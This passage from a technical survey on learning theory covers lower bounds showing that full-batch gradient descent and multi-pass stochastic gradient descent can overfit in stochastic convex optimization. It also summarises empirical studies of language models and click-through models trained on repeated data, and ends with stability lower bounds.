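Gradient descent fits a model by repeatedly moving its parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the training risk fastest. The full-batch version uses all n training examples in each step. The lower bounds for this algorithm concern stochastic convex optimization, where the loss is convex and Lipschitz in the d parameters. Some algorithms achieve an excess risk of order 1/√n on every problem in this setting, however large d is, and no algorithm can guarantee a better rate. Gradient descent with its usual settings can have a much higher excess risk when d is large compared with n, even though it always brings the training risk close to its minimum.

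### Optimization error and stability

Let w be a vector of parameters in a ball of radius 1, and let F_S(w) be its training risk. Gradient descent starts at w₀ = 0 and takes T steps of the form

wₜ = Π[wₜ₋₁ − η∇F_S(wₜ₋₁)].

Here η is the step size, ∇F_S is the gradient, and Π moves any vector that has left the ball to the nearest point inside it. The output is the average of w₁, …, w_T. A convex loss can have kinks where it has no single gradient, such as |w| at zero. At a kink the algorithm uses a subgradient, the slope of any line that touches the graph there and never rises above it. For |w| at zero, any slope from −1 to 1 is a subgradient.

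The optimization error is the output's training risk minus the lowest training risk of any allowed model. For a 1-Lipschitz loss, it is at most

η/2 + 1/(2ηT).

The first term accounts for overshooting. The second is large when the steps, which cover a total distance of at most ηT, are too short or too few to reach a minimum. With n = 10,000 and the common choice of T = n and η = 1/√n = 0.01, the optimization error is at most 0.01. *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Livni, 2024) showed that the order of this bound, η + 1/(ηT), is the best possible even for a model with one parameter.

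The expected excess risk is at most the expected optimization error plus the expected gap, so any serious overfitting has to come from the gap. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, bounded the gap through stability. They proved that replacing one training example moves the output by a distance of at most

4(η√T + ηT/n).

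A 1-Lipschitz loss changes by at most the distance moved, so the same expression bounds the uniform stability γ, and therefore the expected gap.

The proof compares two runs of gradient descent whose training sets differ in one example. At any point, the two training gradients differ by at most 2/n, which over T steps adds a distance of order ηT/n. If the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually, and the steps are not too long, nothing else drives the runs apart. At a kink, however, a step can separate two runs even if they use the same gradient rule on the same loss. For example, with the loss |w| and a step size of 0.1, runs at 0.001 and −0.001 move to −0.099 and 0.099, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.198. Convexity implies that each such step adds at most 4η² to the squared distance. After T steps the squared distance is at most 4η²T, and its square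 root gives the term of order η√T.

For T = n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the bound is 4.04. No two points in the ball are more than 2 apart, so the bound is vacuous and leaves open whether gradient descent overfits with these settings.

### Minimizers that fit the sample and fail on new data

Gradient descent can overfit only if some models have low training risk and high population risk. In *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Feldman (2016) built a problem that has such models whenever n is at most d/6.

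His construction starts with 2^(d/6) directions, which are vectors of length 1 whose inner products with each other are at most ½. Each training example is a random subset V of these directions, which includes each one with probability one half. The loss of a model w is

max{½, the largest inner product of w with a direction in V}.

This loss is a maximum of linear functions and a constant, so it is convex and 1-Lipschitz. If w is one of the directions, its loss is 1 on examples that include it and ½ on the others, so its population risk is ¾. The minimum population risk is ½, which w = 0 achieves.

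Any given direction is missing from all n examples with probability 2^(−n). For d = 600 and n = 100 there are 2^100 directions, so on average one is missing, and the probability that at least one is missing is about 0.63. A missing direction has a training risk of ½, the lowest possible, so it is an ERM, but its excess risk is ¼. As in the VC lower bounds, the failure comes from something missing from the training set, but here it affects only some ERMs. The model w = 0 is also an ERM and has no excess risk.

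Feldman proved that some ERM needs at least order d/ε examples to reach excess risk ε. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that order d/ε + 1/ε² examples are enough for every ERM, up to logarithmic factors. With n examples, the worst ERM has an excess risk of order d/n + 1/√n.

Gradient descent does well on Feldman's problem because it starts at zero, where the loss is flat, and never moves. Feldman therefore asked whether some problem has a unique bad minimizer whose training risk is noticeably lower than that of any good model. Gradient descent would easily find such a minimizer.

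### Steering gradient descent to a bad minimizer

Bassily and colleagues constructed a problem in which a tiny gradient makes gradient descent move a long way. Nearly every training example has the loss max{0, w(1), …, w(d)}, where w(k) is the k-th parameter. One rare example instead has a very slight slope that favours positive parameters. Gradient descent stays at zero unless the training set contains this rare example, in which case the first step makes every parameter slightly positive. Each later step lowers a different parameter by about η. These moves are at right angles, so the total distance after T steps is about η√T, which is 1 for T = 10,000 and η = 0.01. The stability bound therefore has the right order.

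Instability alone does not cause overfitting, however. Every minimizer in this example does well on new data. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, point out that stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example per step, is also unstable here but provably does not overfit in a single pass. They combined the instability with an older construction by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, in which each example penalizes a random half of the parameters. If d is around 2ⁿ or more, some parameter probably escapes penalty in all n examples, and raising it costs nothing in training. In the combined problem, the excess risk of gradient descent is at least of order

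η√T + 1/(ηT),

up to a constant maximum. For this to be below ε, η√T must be below about ε and ηT must be above about 1/ε. Together these require T to be at least of order 1/ε⁴. For ε = 0.01 that is 100 million steps, constants aside, against 10,000 for stochastic gradient descent.

This result is weak because it requires an enormous dimension. It shows only that the training set must grow with log d, which is hardly a restriction in practice. Schliserman, Sherman and Koren (2024), in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, reduced the dimension to order n² by using Feldman's directions, of which there are exponentially many in d. These directions are harder to exploit because finding the missing one requires the whole training set. In the older construction, a single example is enough to show that a parameter is unsafe to raise, so each example can hold down the parameters it penalizes.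 Schliserman and colleagues therefore added a part to the loss that records the training set in the iterates. They also used many copies of Feldman's function and arranged for gradient descent to take one step in each, because successive steps within a single copy would interfere. Their losses are differentiable, so gradient descent can overfit even when the loss has no kinks, if the gradient can still change very quickly.

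Livni reduced the dimension to order n. The table shows the dimension at which each theorem gives its strongest bound when T = n and η is of order 1/√n.

| Lower bound | Dimension | Growth in n needed to avoid failure |
|---|---|---|
| Amir and colleagues (2021) | about 32n × 2ⁿ | log d |
| Schliserman and colleagues (2024) | about 180n² | √d |
| Livni (2024) | about 1,032n | d |

The proof by Schliserman and colleagues applies only when gradient descent runs for more than about ten million steps. At n = 20 million, the three formulas give a six-million-digit number, 7 × 10¹⁶, and 2 × 10¹⁰, respectively.

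### Livni's theorem

Livni's theorem holds for any step size, any n, any T of at least 10 and any d of at least 4,096. For each choice of these, there is a distribution and a convex, 4-Lipschitz loss with d + 1 parameters such that, with probability at least one half, the output's population risk exceeds that of w = 0 by at least

(1/139,264) × min{d/(1,032n), 1} × min{η√T, 1}.

If T is larger than d³/136, d³/136 replaces T in the formula. Gradient descent starts at w = 0, so it ends with a worse model than it had before training. The same bound holds if the algorithm outputs its last iterate, or the average of any number of final iterates, instead of the average of all iterates.

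The proof needs a missing direction, as in Feldman's problem. Livni uses more than e^(d/258) vectors of zeros and ones, each with at least 7d/16 ones. Any two share at most 5d/16 of them. If each example included a given vector with probability one half, that vector would almost certainly appear in the training set when n is as large as d. Livni therefore lowers the probability to the smaller of d/(516n) and ¼. With probability at least 0.63, some vector v* is then missing from all n examples. But a new example also includes v* with only the lowered probability, so moving towards v* is penalized less often on new data than it would be with probability one half. This is why the theorem has the factor d/n.

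A steering function then moves the iterates towards v*. Its simplest form, max{0, −w(1), …, −w(d)}, penalizes negative parameters. At w = 0 all the parameters tie, so raising any one of them by η is a valid subgradient step. Suppose for now that the algorithm always raises a parameter that is still zero and for which v* has a one. If η = 0.01 and v* has 10,000 ones, then after 10,000 steps all of those parameters equal 0.01, so w has length 1 and points exactly along v*. No training example penalizes this w, because the vectors in the examples share too few ones with v* for the loss to rise above its threshold.

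If there were fewer ones than steps, the process would stop early. Livni prolongs it by also penalizing any parameter that is larger than an earlier one. When two neighbours are equal, a step can move η from the later parameter to the earlier one, and the later one can then rise again. For three parameters, the values in units of η go through (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (2, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and so on, and reach (3, 2, 1) after ten steps instead of stopping at (1, 1, 1) after three. With k parameters this takes about k³/6 steps, so the theorem covers T up to order d³. When T is small compared with d, Livni moves whole blocks of parameters together.

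So far, the choice of subgradient in the proof depends on v*, which depends on the training set, but a real gradient rule can use only the current w and one example at a time. Livni solves this with the extra parameter, which works as a label for the training set. Each possible example has its own number, and a very weak term in the loss moves the extra parameter by an amount that depends on the average of these numbers over the training set. Suppose there are two possible examples, A with the number √2 and B with √3. A training set with two As and one B averages (2√2 + √3)/3, and no other mix of three gives that value. With suitable numbers, the extra parameter identifies both the training set and the current step, so a rule that uses only the current position has enough information to choose the right subgradient.

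The theorem holds even without this rule, however the algorithm resolves ties. Gradient descent could visit only finitely many positions, over all training sets and steps. Livni replaces the loss with the maximum of its tangent planes at these positions. The new loss is still convex and has the same values and slopes there. It has no kink at any position where gradient descent computes a gradient, so there is only one gradient to use.

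For η = 1/√T and T up to order n^1.5, the theorem and a standard lower bound for all algorithms together imply an excess risk of at least order d/n + 1/√n. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches the upper bound that Carmon and colleagues proved for every ERM. So in the worst case, gradient descent with these settings is no better than the worst ERM, and the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to d.

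The theorem is of no use for predicting the excess risk at a particular n. With n = 10,000 and η√T = 1, its lower bound is largest from about 10.3 million parameters, where it is only 1/139,264, or about 7 × 10⁻⁶. With 10,000 parameters it falls to 7 × 10⁻⁹. Even an optimal algorithm with an excess risk of 4/√n, a typical guarantee for a 4-Lipschitz loss, would stay above 7 × 10⁻⁶ until n passed 300 billion. The bound is this small partly because the proof relies on a narrow gap. On a suitable scale, the output's inner product with v* is at least 46, its inner product with the vectors in the training set can be as high as 45, and only the difference counts as loss. The true excess risk could be much larger than the bound. By contrast, Feldman's figure of ¼ for the worst ERM is large enough to matter in practice.

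### Problems where every near-exact ERM fails

In the problems of Feldman and Livni, w = 0 is a good model whose training risk is at or near the minimum. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, built a problem with d = 6n that has a unique exact minimizer, which answers Feldman's question. In this problem, with probability at least one half, every model whose training risk is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum has an excess risk above a fixed constant.

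In this problem, each example is a whole number from 1 to 2n, all equally likely. A training set of n examples misses about 61 per cent of the numbers. One third of the parameters form a message, and minimizing the training risk makes the message record which numbers have appeared. The other parameters form a code, and a linking term in the loss lowers the training risk when the code matches the message. The matching code is a bad direction for a version of Feldman's function, which penalizes that code only on numbers missing from the training set. The minimizer therefore has no penalty on the training examples but has one on about 61 per cent of new examples.

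For n = 10,000, n^(−3/2) is one millionth, and the constants in the proof require an even smaller error, below 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. By contrast, some model within order 1/√n of the minimum always does well. It is an open question whether a problem exists in which every model fails at accuracies between these two levels.

Gradient descent becomes a near-exact ERM if it runs for long enough with small steps. Burla and Livni followed its iterates on a similar problem, again with d = 6n, and proved that when ηT is above √n the excess risk is at least of order

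√(ηT/n^1.5),

up to a constant maximum. Livni's theorem had bounded the harm from long steps through η√T. The new bound applies even when η√T is tiny, and so covers the harm from long training. Earlier results of this kind needed a number of steps exponential in n.

The corresponding term in the upper bound by Bassily and colleagues is ηT/n. The table compares the two for n = 10,000, ignoring constants and assuming η√T is negligible.

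| ηT | Lower bound, √(ηT/n^1.5) | Upper bound, ηT/n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 |

The bounds agree at ηT = √n and are furthest apart at ηT = n, where the upper bound first becomes vacuous. The lower bound at ηT = n is of order n^(−1/4), which still goes to zero as n grows, so the two bounds do not determine whether gradient descent learns when trained for that long. By ηT = n^1.5, it can fail completely. The constant in the lower bound is again small, less than 0.0008 in the proof.

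### Smooth losses

If the loss is smooth, the term η√T disappears from the stability bound, and the gap is at most of order ηT/n. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) gives this as the exact order of the gap for convex, Lipschitz and smooth losses.

A problem with one parameter shows how the gap reaches this order. Let the loss be zw, where z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let w be any real number. The population risk is zero for every w. The average of z over the training set is typically about 1/√n away from zero, and gradient descent moves steadily in the direction that exploits this accident. After T steps its expected training risk is −ηT/n, so the expected gap is exactly ηT/n. With n = 10,000 and ηT = 100, this is 0.01. The excess risk here is zero, but Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023), in *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD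 and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, used a similar drift in another one-parameter problem to show that the excess risk can be at least of order

1/(ηT) + ηT/n.

This matches the known upper bound for smooth losses.

These examples require the parameter to be unconstrained. At ηT = n, w has drifted a distance of about √n, or 100 for n = 10,000, far outside a ball of radius 1. Burla and Livni argue that such examples show only that learning is ill-posed without a limit on the parameters, because the losses can become arbitrarily large. Their own lower bounds keep the parameters in the ball but do not apply to smooth losses. It therefore remains open how badly long training can harm gradient descent on smooth losses within the ball.

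Smooth problems can still have bad minimizers. Feldman also gave a smooth version of his problem, in which some ERM has an excess risk of 1/128 when n is at most d/6. But smoothness makes gradient descent more stable, so it does not go far towards a bad minimizer unless training is long.

The upper bound for smooth problems is even smaller, of order 1/(ηT) + 1/n + ηT/n², if a single model has the lowest possible loss on every example. For n = ηT = 10,000 this is 0.0003, whereas the general bound for smooth losses is vacuous. Zhang and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for ηT up to order n. Beyond that, their lower bound is 1/(ηT) + 1/n, which does not increase with longer training. They conjecture that the upper bound is too large there, and support this with an analysis of one-parameter problems and linear regression.

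### Choosing the step size and the number of steps

For losses that may have kinks, the stability bound gives a useful guarantee if gradient descent takes many more, much shorter steps. The table compares two settings for n = 10,000 and a 1-Lipschitz loss, using the constants in the upper bounds.

| | T = n, η = 1/√n | T = n², η = n^(−3/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 10,000 | 100 million |
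| Step size | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| ηT | 100 | 100 |
| η√T | 1 | 0.01 |
| Optimization error, at most | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Expected gap, at most | 4.04 (vacuous) | 0.08 |
| Expected excess risk, at most | no useful guarantee | 0.085 |
| Gradients of single examples | 10⁸ | 10¹² |

Both settings allow the same total movement and give similar bounds on training risk. They differ at kinks, where short steps hardly overshoot and so do little to separate two runs. Steps four times shorter still, with T = n², lower the guarantee to 0.04. Bassily and colleagues showed that with fewer than order n² steps, no choice of step sizes brings their upper bound down to order 1/√n. Amir and colleagues proved a lower bound showing that the algorithm itself has this limit, at least in high dimensions.

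Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training risk does not remove the need for so many steps. Amir and colleagues proved that gradient descent with this penalty and the usually recommended step sizes can have an excess risk of order 1/(λ√T) + λ. With λ = 0.01, this is about 1 after 10,000 steps and 0.02 after 100 million, ignoring constants. The penalty does keep the exact minimizer of the penalized risk from overfitting, but gradient descent takes many steps to get close enough to it.

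The right choice therefore depends on d and on the loss. If d is far below n, the bound by Carmon and colleagues applies to any ERM, and the usual T = n is safe. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, d/n + 1/√n is 0.02. T = n is also safe if the loss is smooth, with a guarantee of about 0.03 in the table's setting. The bounds give a reason to use T = n² or a different algorithm only when the loss has kinks or very abrupt changes of slope and d is comparable to n or larger. One pass of stochastic gradient descent has an excess risk of order 1/√n and needs only 10,000 single-example gradients when n = 10,000, but *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) shows that a second pass can greatly increase that risk. Low training risk does not rule out overfitting in any of these cases, because gradient descent also achieves it on the problems where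 it overfits.

These problems are contrived, since nobody trains a model with a loss that hides a record of the training set in an extra parameter. Burla and Livni accept that their result does not show failure on every convex problem, or on a typical one. But they argue that stochastic gradient descent, ERM with a suitable penalty, and gradient descent with short steps all succeed on every problem in the class, with a number of examples that does not depend on d. That includes the contrived problems, on which every near-exact ERM fails. The success of these algorithms therefore cannot come from a property that the minimizers of all convex problems share.

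This is a good explanation of why these algorithms work, but a weaker reason to expect trouble on a particular dataset. Bad minimizers can exist without complicated losses, since Feldman built another version of his problem with at most d/2 different losses, each computable in time proportional to d. But steering gradient descent to a bad minimizer has so far taken much more elaborate constructions. Livni's loss also depends on n, η and T, so the theorem, like other worst-case bounds, does not give a learning curve for any one problem. Anyone who has already trained with T = n can measure the error on a few thousand held-out examples, which takes far less computation than 10¹² gradients computed as a precaution.

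## Stochastic gradient descent over one pass and several passes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one training example per step. A pass, or epoch, uses each of the n training examples once. In stochastic convex optimization, one pass achieves the optimal excess risk of order 1/√n, but on some problems a second pass makes the excess risk much larger. Language models nevertheless tend to improve over several passes.

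### The argument for one pass

Let w* be the best model in the ball of radius 1, and let the loss be 1-Lipschitz. At step t, SGD computes the gradient g of the loss on example zₜ at its current position wₜ₋₁, moves by −ηg, and returns to the ball if it has left it. Expanding the squared distance to w* gives

‖wₜ − w*‖² ≤ ‖wₜ₋₁ − w*‖² − 2η g·(wₜ₋₁ − w*) + η².

Because the loss is convex, g·(wₜ₋₁ − w*) is at least the loss of wₜ₋₁ on zₜ minus the loss of w* on zₜ. So if the current model does worse than w* on this example by more than η/2, the step brings it closer to w*. The squared distance starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, which limits how often this can happen. Adding up the n steps shows that the average difference in loss is at most

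1/(2ηn) + η/2.

This holds for any examples in any order. Randomness is needed only to relate the loss on zₜ to the population risk. In the first pass, wₜ₋₁ depends only on earlier examples, so zₜ is independent of it, as a test example would be, and the expected loss of wₜ₋₁ on zₜ equals its expected population risk. The formula therefore bounds the average expected excess risk of the positions that SGD visits. By convexity, the expected excess risk of the average position is no larger. With η = 1/√n the bound is 1/√n, or 0.01 for n = 10,000.

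This proof, which goes back to work by Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin in 1983, uses each model's loss on an example before the model has learned from it. It does not use the gap or the output's training risk. It fails from the start of the second pass, because wₜ₋₁ then already depends on zₜ.

### A large gap with a low population risk

Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that training risk and population risk can differ by order η√n after one pass, for step sizes η up to about 1/√n. At η = 1/√n this difference is a constant, even though the excess risk is of order 1/√n.

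In this problem, each example is a long list of zeros and ones, and ones are very rare. The main part of the loss is the length of w, counting only the parameters where the example has a one. On a new example this is close to zero for almost any w. But the list is so long that, at each step, some parameter has a one in every example so far. A second part of the loss uses extra coordinates of w to record such parameters, and it makes SGD move one of these parameters by η. Later examples almost certainly have a zero at that parameter, so no later step reverses the move.

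For n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, w ends with a length of about 1. The first training example penalizes nearly all of the moves and the last one penalizes hardly any. The average penalty is about two thirds over the training set and almost zero on a new example.

That proof needs more than 2^(4n) parameters. Schliserman and colleagues reduced this to order n², and Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni to order n log n in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. They look for a direction that is present in all of the first n/16 examples and absent from the rest, and steer SGD towards it. With probability at least one half, the training risk at η = 1/√n exceeds that of w = 0 by at least 1/365.

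The generalization gap, population risk minus training risk, is negative in these problems because SGD does worse on its training examples than on new ones. Koren and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap's absolute value, which is therefore not a lower bound on population risk. They also show that one pass at η = 1/√n cannot have a large positive gap, because its excess risk is small and the lowest training risk of any model is, on average, at most 8/√n below that of w*. A reader who sees a large gap reported therefore needs to check its sign before concluding that the algorithm learns badly.

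### The second pass

Vansover-Hager and colleagues also proved a lower bound on excess risk itself. It holds for any n of at least 24, any step size and any number of passes from 2 to n². For each choice of these, there is a distribution and a convex, 4-Lipschitz loss with 512n + 1 parameters such that, with probability at least one half, the excess risk after T steps is at least of order

η√T + 1/(ηT),

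up to a constant maximum. The loss is not smooth. Reshuffling the examples between passes doesn't help, and neither does a different choice of gradient at kinks or averaging over the final iterates.

With η = 1/√n, the first term is 1.4 after two passes, so a second pass can raise the excess risk from order 1/√n to a constant. The constant in the proof is only about 0.006, but unlike the one-pass guarantee, it does not shrink as n grows.

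As in Livni's proof, the problem combines Feldman's function with a term that steers the iterates towards a direction missing from all n examples. SGD cannot identify such a direction during the first pass. If the iterate moved towards a direction missing from the first 5,000 of 10,000 examples, about half of the remaining examples would include that direction and push the iterate back.

The main parameters, w, therefore stay at zero during the first pass, where the loss is lowest. An extra parameter, like Livni's, records which examples SGD has used. By the end of the pass it identifies the whole training set, so SGD can move w towards the missing direction. No training example includes that direction, so none of them moves w back during the second pass. When SGD makes two passes, w reaches the missing direction by the middle of the second. A new example includes this direction with probability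 one half, and when it does, its loss is higher than it would be at w = 0.

A smaller step size reduces the damage only slightly. For n = 10,000, the table shows the step size that minimizes η√T + 1/(ηT) and the resulting value, ignoring constants. The first row uses the one-pass bound instead.

| Passes | Best step size | Order of worst-case excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.17 |
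| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.02 |

In the worst case, then, SGD needs about n passes with tiny steps, or about n² steps in total, to get back to the error that one pass achieves. Full-batch gradient descent also needed n² steps to reach that error.

Stability bounds do not distinguish between passes. For SGD, the bound by Bassily and colleagues is 2η√T + 4ηT/n, which at η = 0.01 is 2.04 after one pass and 2.9 after two, so it is vacuous in both cases. After one pass it also does not indicate the excess risk, which is at most 0.01. The standard argument adds a bound on the size of the gap to a bound on the optimization error. In the first pass, the gap can be large and negative while the optimization error is large and positive, so the two nearly cancel. No refinement of stability can avoid this problem, because average stability equals the gap.

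From the end of the second pass onward, the stability argument gives an upper bound on expected excess risk of order η√T + 1/(ηT) + ηT/n. The last term is no larger than the first for up to n passes, so the upper bound matches the lower bound over that range. How the risk rises during the second pass is an open question.

Occasional repeats do not cause this harm. Koren and colleagues analysed SGD that draws each example at random, with replacement, from a training set of n examples. After n draws, it has used some examples several times and missed about 37 per cent of the training set. With a suitable average of the iterates, its excess risk is still of order 1/√n. The lower bound by Vansover-Hager and colleagues applies to this version only after on the order of n log n draws, when SGD has probably used every example.

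SGD is also much safer with smooth losses, where its stability bound, of order ηT/n, is only about 0.02 after two passes at η = 0.01. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) shows that in the convex setting, SGD with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, keeps an excess risk of order 1/√n over any number of passes if the step size is inversely proportional to the number of steps. The same schedule fails for losses with kinks, because with η = √n/T the term η√T is still 0.7 after two passes.

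### Language models trained on repeated text

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers have usually trained on most text only once, but the supply of good text grows more slowly than computing power, so they increasingly repeat text. Several groups have measured how repetition affects the loss on held-out text.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 14 million to 2 billion parameters. They compared each multi-pass run with one pass over the same text and with one pass over an equal amount of fresh text. In their main experiments, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four to ten passes, and this took more passes when the training run was longer relative to the model's size.

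They also found a formula for how much repetition increases the loss. Let z be the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. The loss, in bits per byte of text, is then about 0.02 × z^1.07 higher than with the same amount of fresh text. For four passes over a text with five tokens per parameter, z is about 0.6 and the loss is about 0.01 higher.

The best number of passes depends heavily on the training method. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tuned the learning rate and the weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step. Their largest models needed a weight decay about 30 times the usual value. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, also tuned the batch size, the number of text sequences per step, and found that smaller batches than usual work best. Min then rearranged the documents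 into new sequences for every pass and changed how the model handles its table of token vectors.

| Study | Unique tokens | Parameters | Passes at the lowest held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and Xiong | 1 billion | 127 million | 15 |
| Chai and Xiong | 1 billion | 2 billion | 4 |
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million | 150 million | 16 |
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million | 1.4 billion | 8 |
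| Min, tuned batch size | 1 billion | 153 million | 112 |
| Min, tuned batch size | 1 billion | 1.5 billion | 20 |
| Min, all changes | 1 billion | 153 million | 240 |
| Min, all changes | 1 billion | 1.5 billion | 32 |

In every study, larger models reached their lowest loss after fewer passes over the same text. The studies used different text and optimizers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one choice. But Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, which probably explains part of their low numbers. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026), raising the weight decay tenfold cut the fitted overfitting coefficient by about 70 per cent.

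The order of the data also affects the loss. With large batches and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Min got a loss of 3.205 from repeating identical batches, 3.124 from reshuffling the sequences and 3.064 from rearranging the documents. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports that networks that predict the forces between atoms overfit when trained for 100 passes on 1 per cent of the data. Adding altered copies of the examples restored the trend seen in one-pass training.

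Chai and Xiong also tried repeating each portion of text several times in a row. This nearly closed the gap between loss on seen and unseen text, but it made the model worse, raising held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

Repeating a small part of the training data many times can do more damage than that part's share of the data suggests. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, drew 10 per cent of the training tokens from a small repeated pool and the rest from fresh text. Loss was highest at intermediate repeat counts, at 1.0 to 4.2 per cent above the loss without repetition. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times, which gave no better results than training on fresh text with two thirds of the computation.

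Fine-tuning is further training on a small specialized dataset. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for the same number of fine-tuning steps, many passes over a small set of worked reasoning examples could give a better model than one pass over a larger set.

### Networks that a second pass harms

Some real networks that predict whether a user will click on an item get worse as soon as the second pass begins. *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (2022) named this the "one-epoch phenomenon" after observing it in Alibaba's advertising system. These models store a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each user and item, and a shared network turns the embeddings into a prediction. Li and Lyu (2025), in *Adaptive Regularization for Large-Scale Sparse Feature Embedding Models*,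 attribute the problem to the many embeddings for rarely seen users or items, and prevent it by shrinking those embeddings more strongly.

Lettich and Gupta (2026) measured the effect on three public datasets in *Beyond One Epoch*. The table gives the AUC on test data, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

| Dataset | One pass | Two passes | Four passes | Four passes with a penalty |
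|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avazu (advertisements) | 0.7405 | 0.7148 | 0.6837 | 0.7547 |
| MovieLens (films) | 0.6766 | 0.6436 | 0.5097 | 0.6824 |
| Amazon (electronics) | 0.8523 | 0.8594 | 0.8233 | 0.8754 |

The proposed explanation is that the first pass leaves a trace of each example's label in the embeddings, and the shared network learns to rely on these traces in the second pass. Suppose the embedding is a single number, the average of a user's past ratings, and that users' true averages and the noise in each rating both have variance 1. After one rating, the stored number is that rating, so it predicts the old rating exactly, but the best prediction of a new rating is half the stored number. A network that learns to use the full number raises its expected squared error on new ratings by 0.5. With ten ratings per user, using the full number raises the error by only 0.009.

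To test this, Lettich and Gupta created the same conditions within a single pass by updating the embeddings on each batch before training the shared network on it. Validation loss rose by 1.9 to 13.1 per cent compared with ordinary training, whereas the reverse order changed it by less than 0.5 per cent. The penalty in the last column of the table discourages the network from relying on embeddings trained on little data. With this penalty, four passes outperformed one on all three datasets.

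### Worst-case problems and measured ones

The lower bound for two passes is a worst-case result that applies only to convex losses. The losses of these networks are not convex, and the bound does not imply that language data or click data are a bad case. A network that improves for 100 passes therefore does not contradict the theorem, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the network to get worse.

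The number of parameters does not explain the difference. If each 4,096-token sequence counts as one example, Min's pool of a billion tokens holds about 244,000 examples. Even the model with 153 million parameters has over 600 parameters per example, more than the 512 in the theorem, but it improved for 112 passes.

A more important difference is how much is left to learn after the first pass. In the theorem's problem, SGD is still at the best model, w = 0, when the second pass begins, so any movement can only make the model worse. A language model after one pass is still far from the best it could do with the same text. Further passes lower its training risk, and its population risk also falls as long as the gap between them grows more slowly than the training risk falls. This is compatible with the one-pass rate being optimal, because that rate is optimal only in the worst case.

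The click models resemble the theorem most closely, because in both cases the first pass stores information about individual examples, and later steps use it in a way that worsens generalization. But the theorem relies on an artificial loss to produce this effect, whereas in the click models it results from ordinary training on rare users and items. The penalty's success also shows that the harm can be removed without giving up the additional passes.

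One pass is the safe choice when the loss is convex with kinks, there are far more parameters than examples, and there is no held-out data. With held-out data, it is better to measure the held-out loss after each pass and keep the best model. The one-pass model is among the candidates, so an unhelpful second pass wastes computation but adds only a small error from choosing between the models.

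## How tight the stability and mutual-information bounds are

The stability bound was vacuous for gradient descent with T = n steps, and the algorithm can indeed fail in that setting. The mutual information bound was infinite for the sample mean, even though the sample mean learns well. Two kinds of lower bound help distinguish these cases. One shows how large the generalization gap can be for an algorithm that meets an upper bound's assumptions, and the other shows how much information any good learner must reveal about its data.

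### A stable algorithm with a gap of order γ

Uniform stability limits the expected gap to γ. For the gap on a single training set, Bousquet and Elisseeff proved a bound of order γ√n + L/√n in 2002, where L is the largest possible loss. Feldman and Vondrak, and then Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy in 2020, reduced the first term to order γ log n. With γ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, that term falls from 1 to about 0.09, ignoring constants.

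Qinghua Liu and Zhou Lu showed in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* that there is little left to gain. For any n and any γ up to L, they constructed a distribution, a loss between 0 and L, and a γ-stable algorithm whose gap is at least

γ/4 + L/(32√n)

with probability at least 3/64. For L = 1, γ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.0028.

Their problem has 4n² mutually perpendicular directions. Each example is a vector along one of them, pointing either way with equal probability. Its length is a in half of the directions and 2a in the other half, where a = L/4. The task is to reproduce the vector, and the loss is the distance between the prediction and the vector. The algorithm ignores which way a new vector points and predicts a much shorter vector along the same direction, with length g if the new vector has length a and 2g if it has length 2a, where g = γ/4. The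 prediction points the way most training examples in that direction point. If there are no such examples, the algorithm predicts zero.

Replacing one training example can at most reverse a prediction of length 2g, which moves it by 4g, so the algorithm is γ-stable. Moving the prediction closer to one of the two possible vectors does not reduce the error on new data, because it moves the prediction farther from the other by the same amount. The population risk is therefore always the average length, 1.5a.

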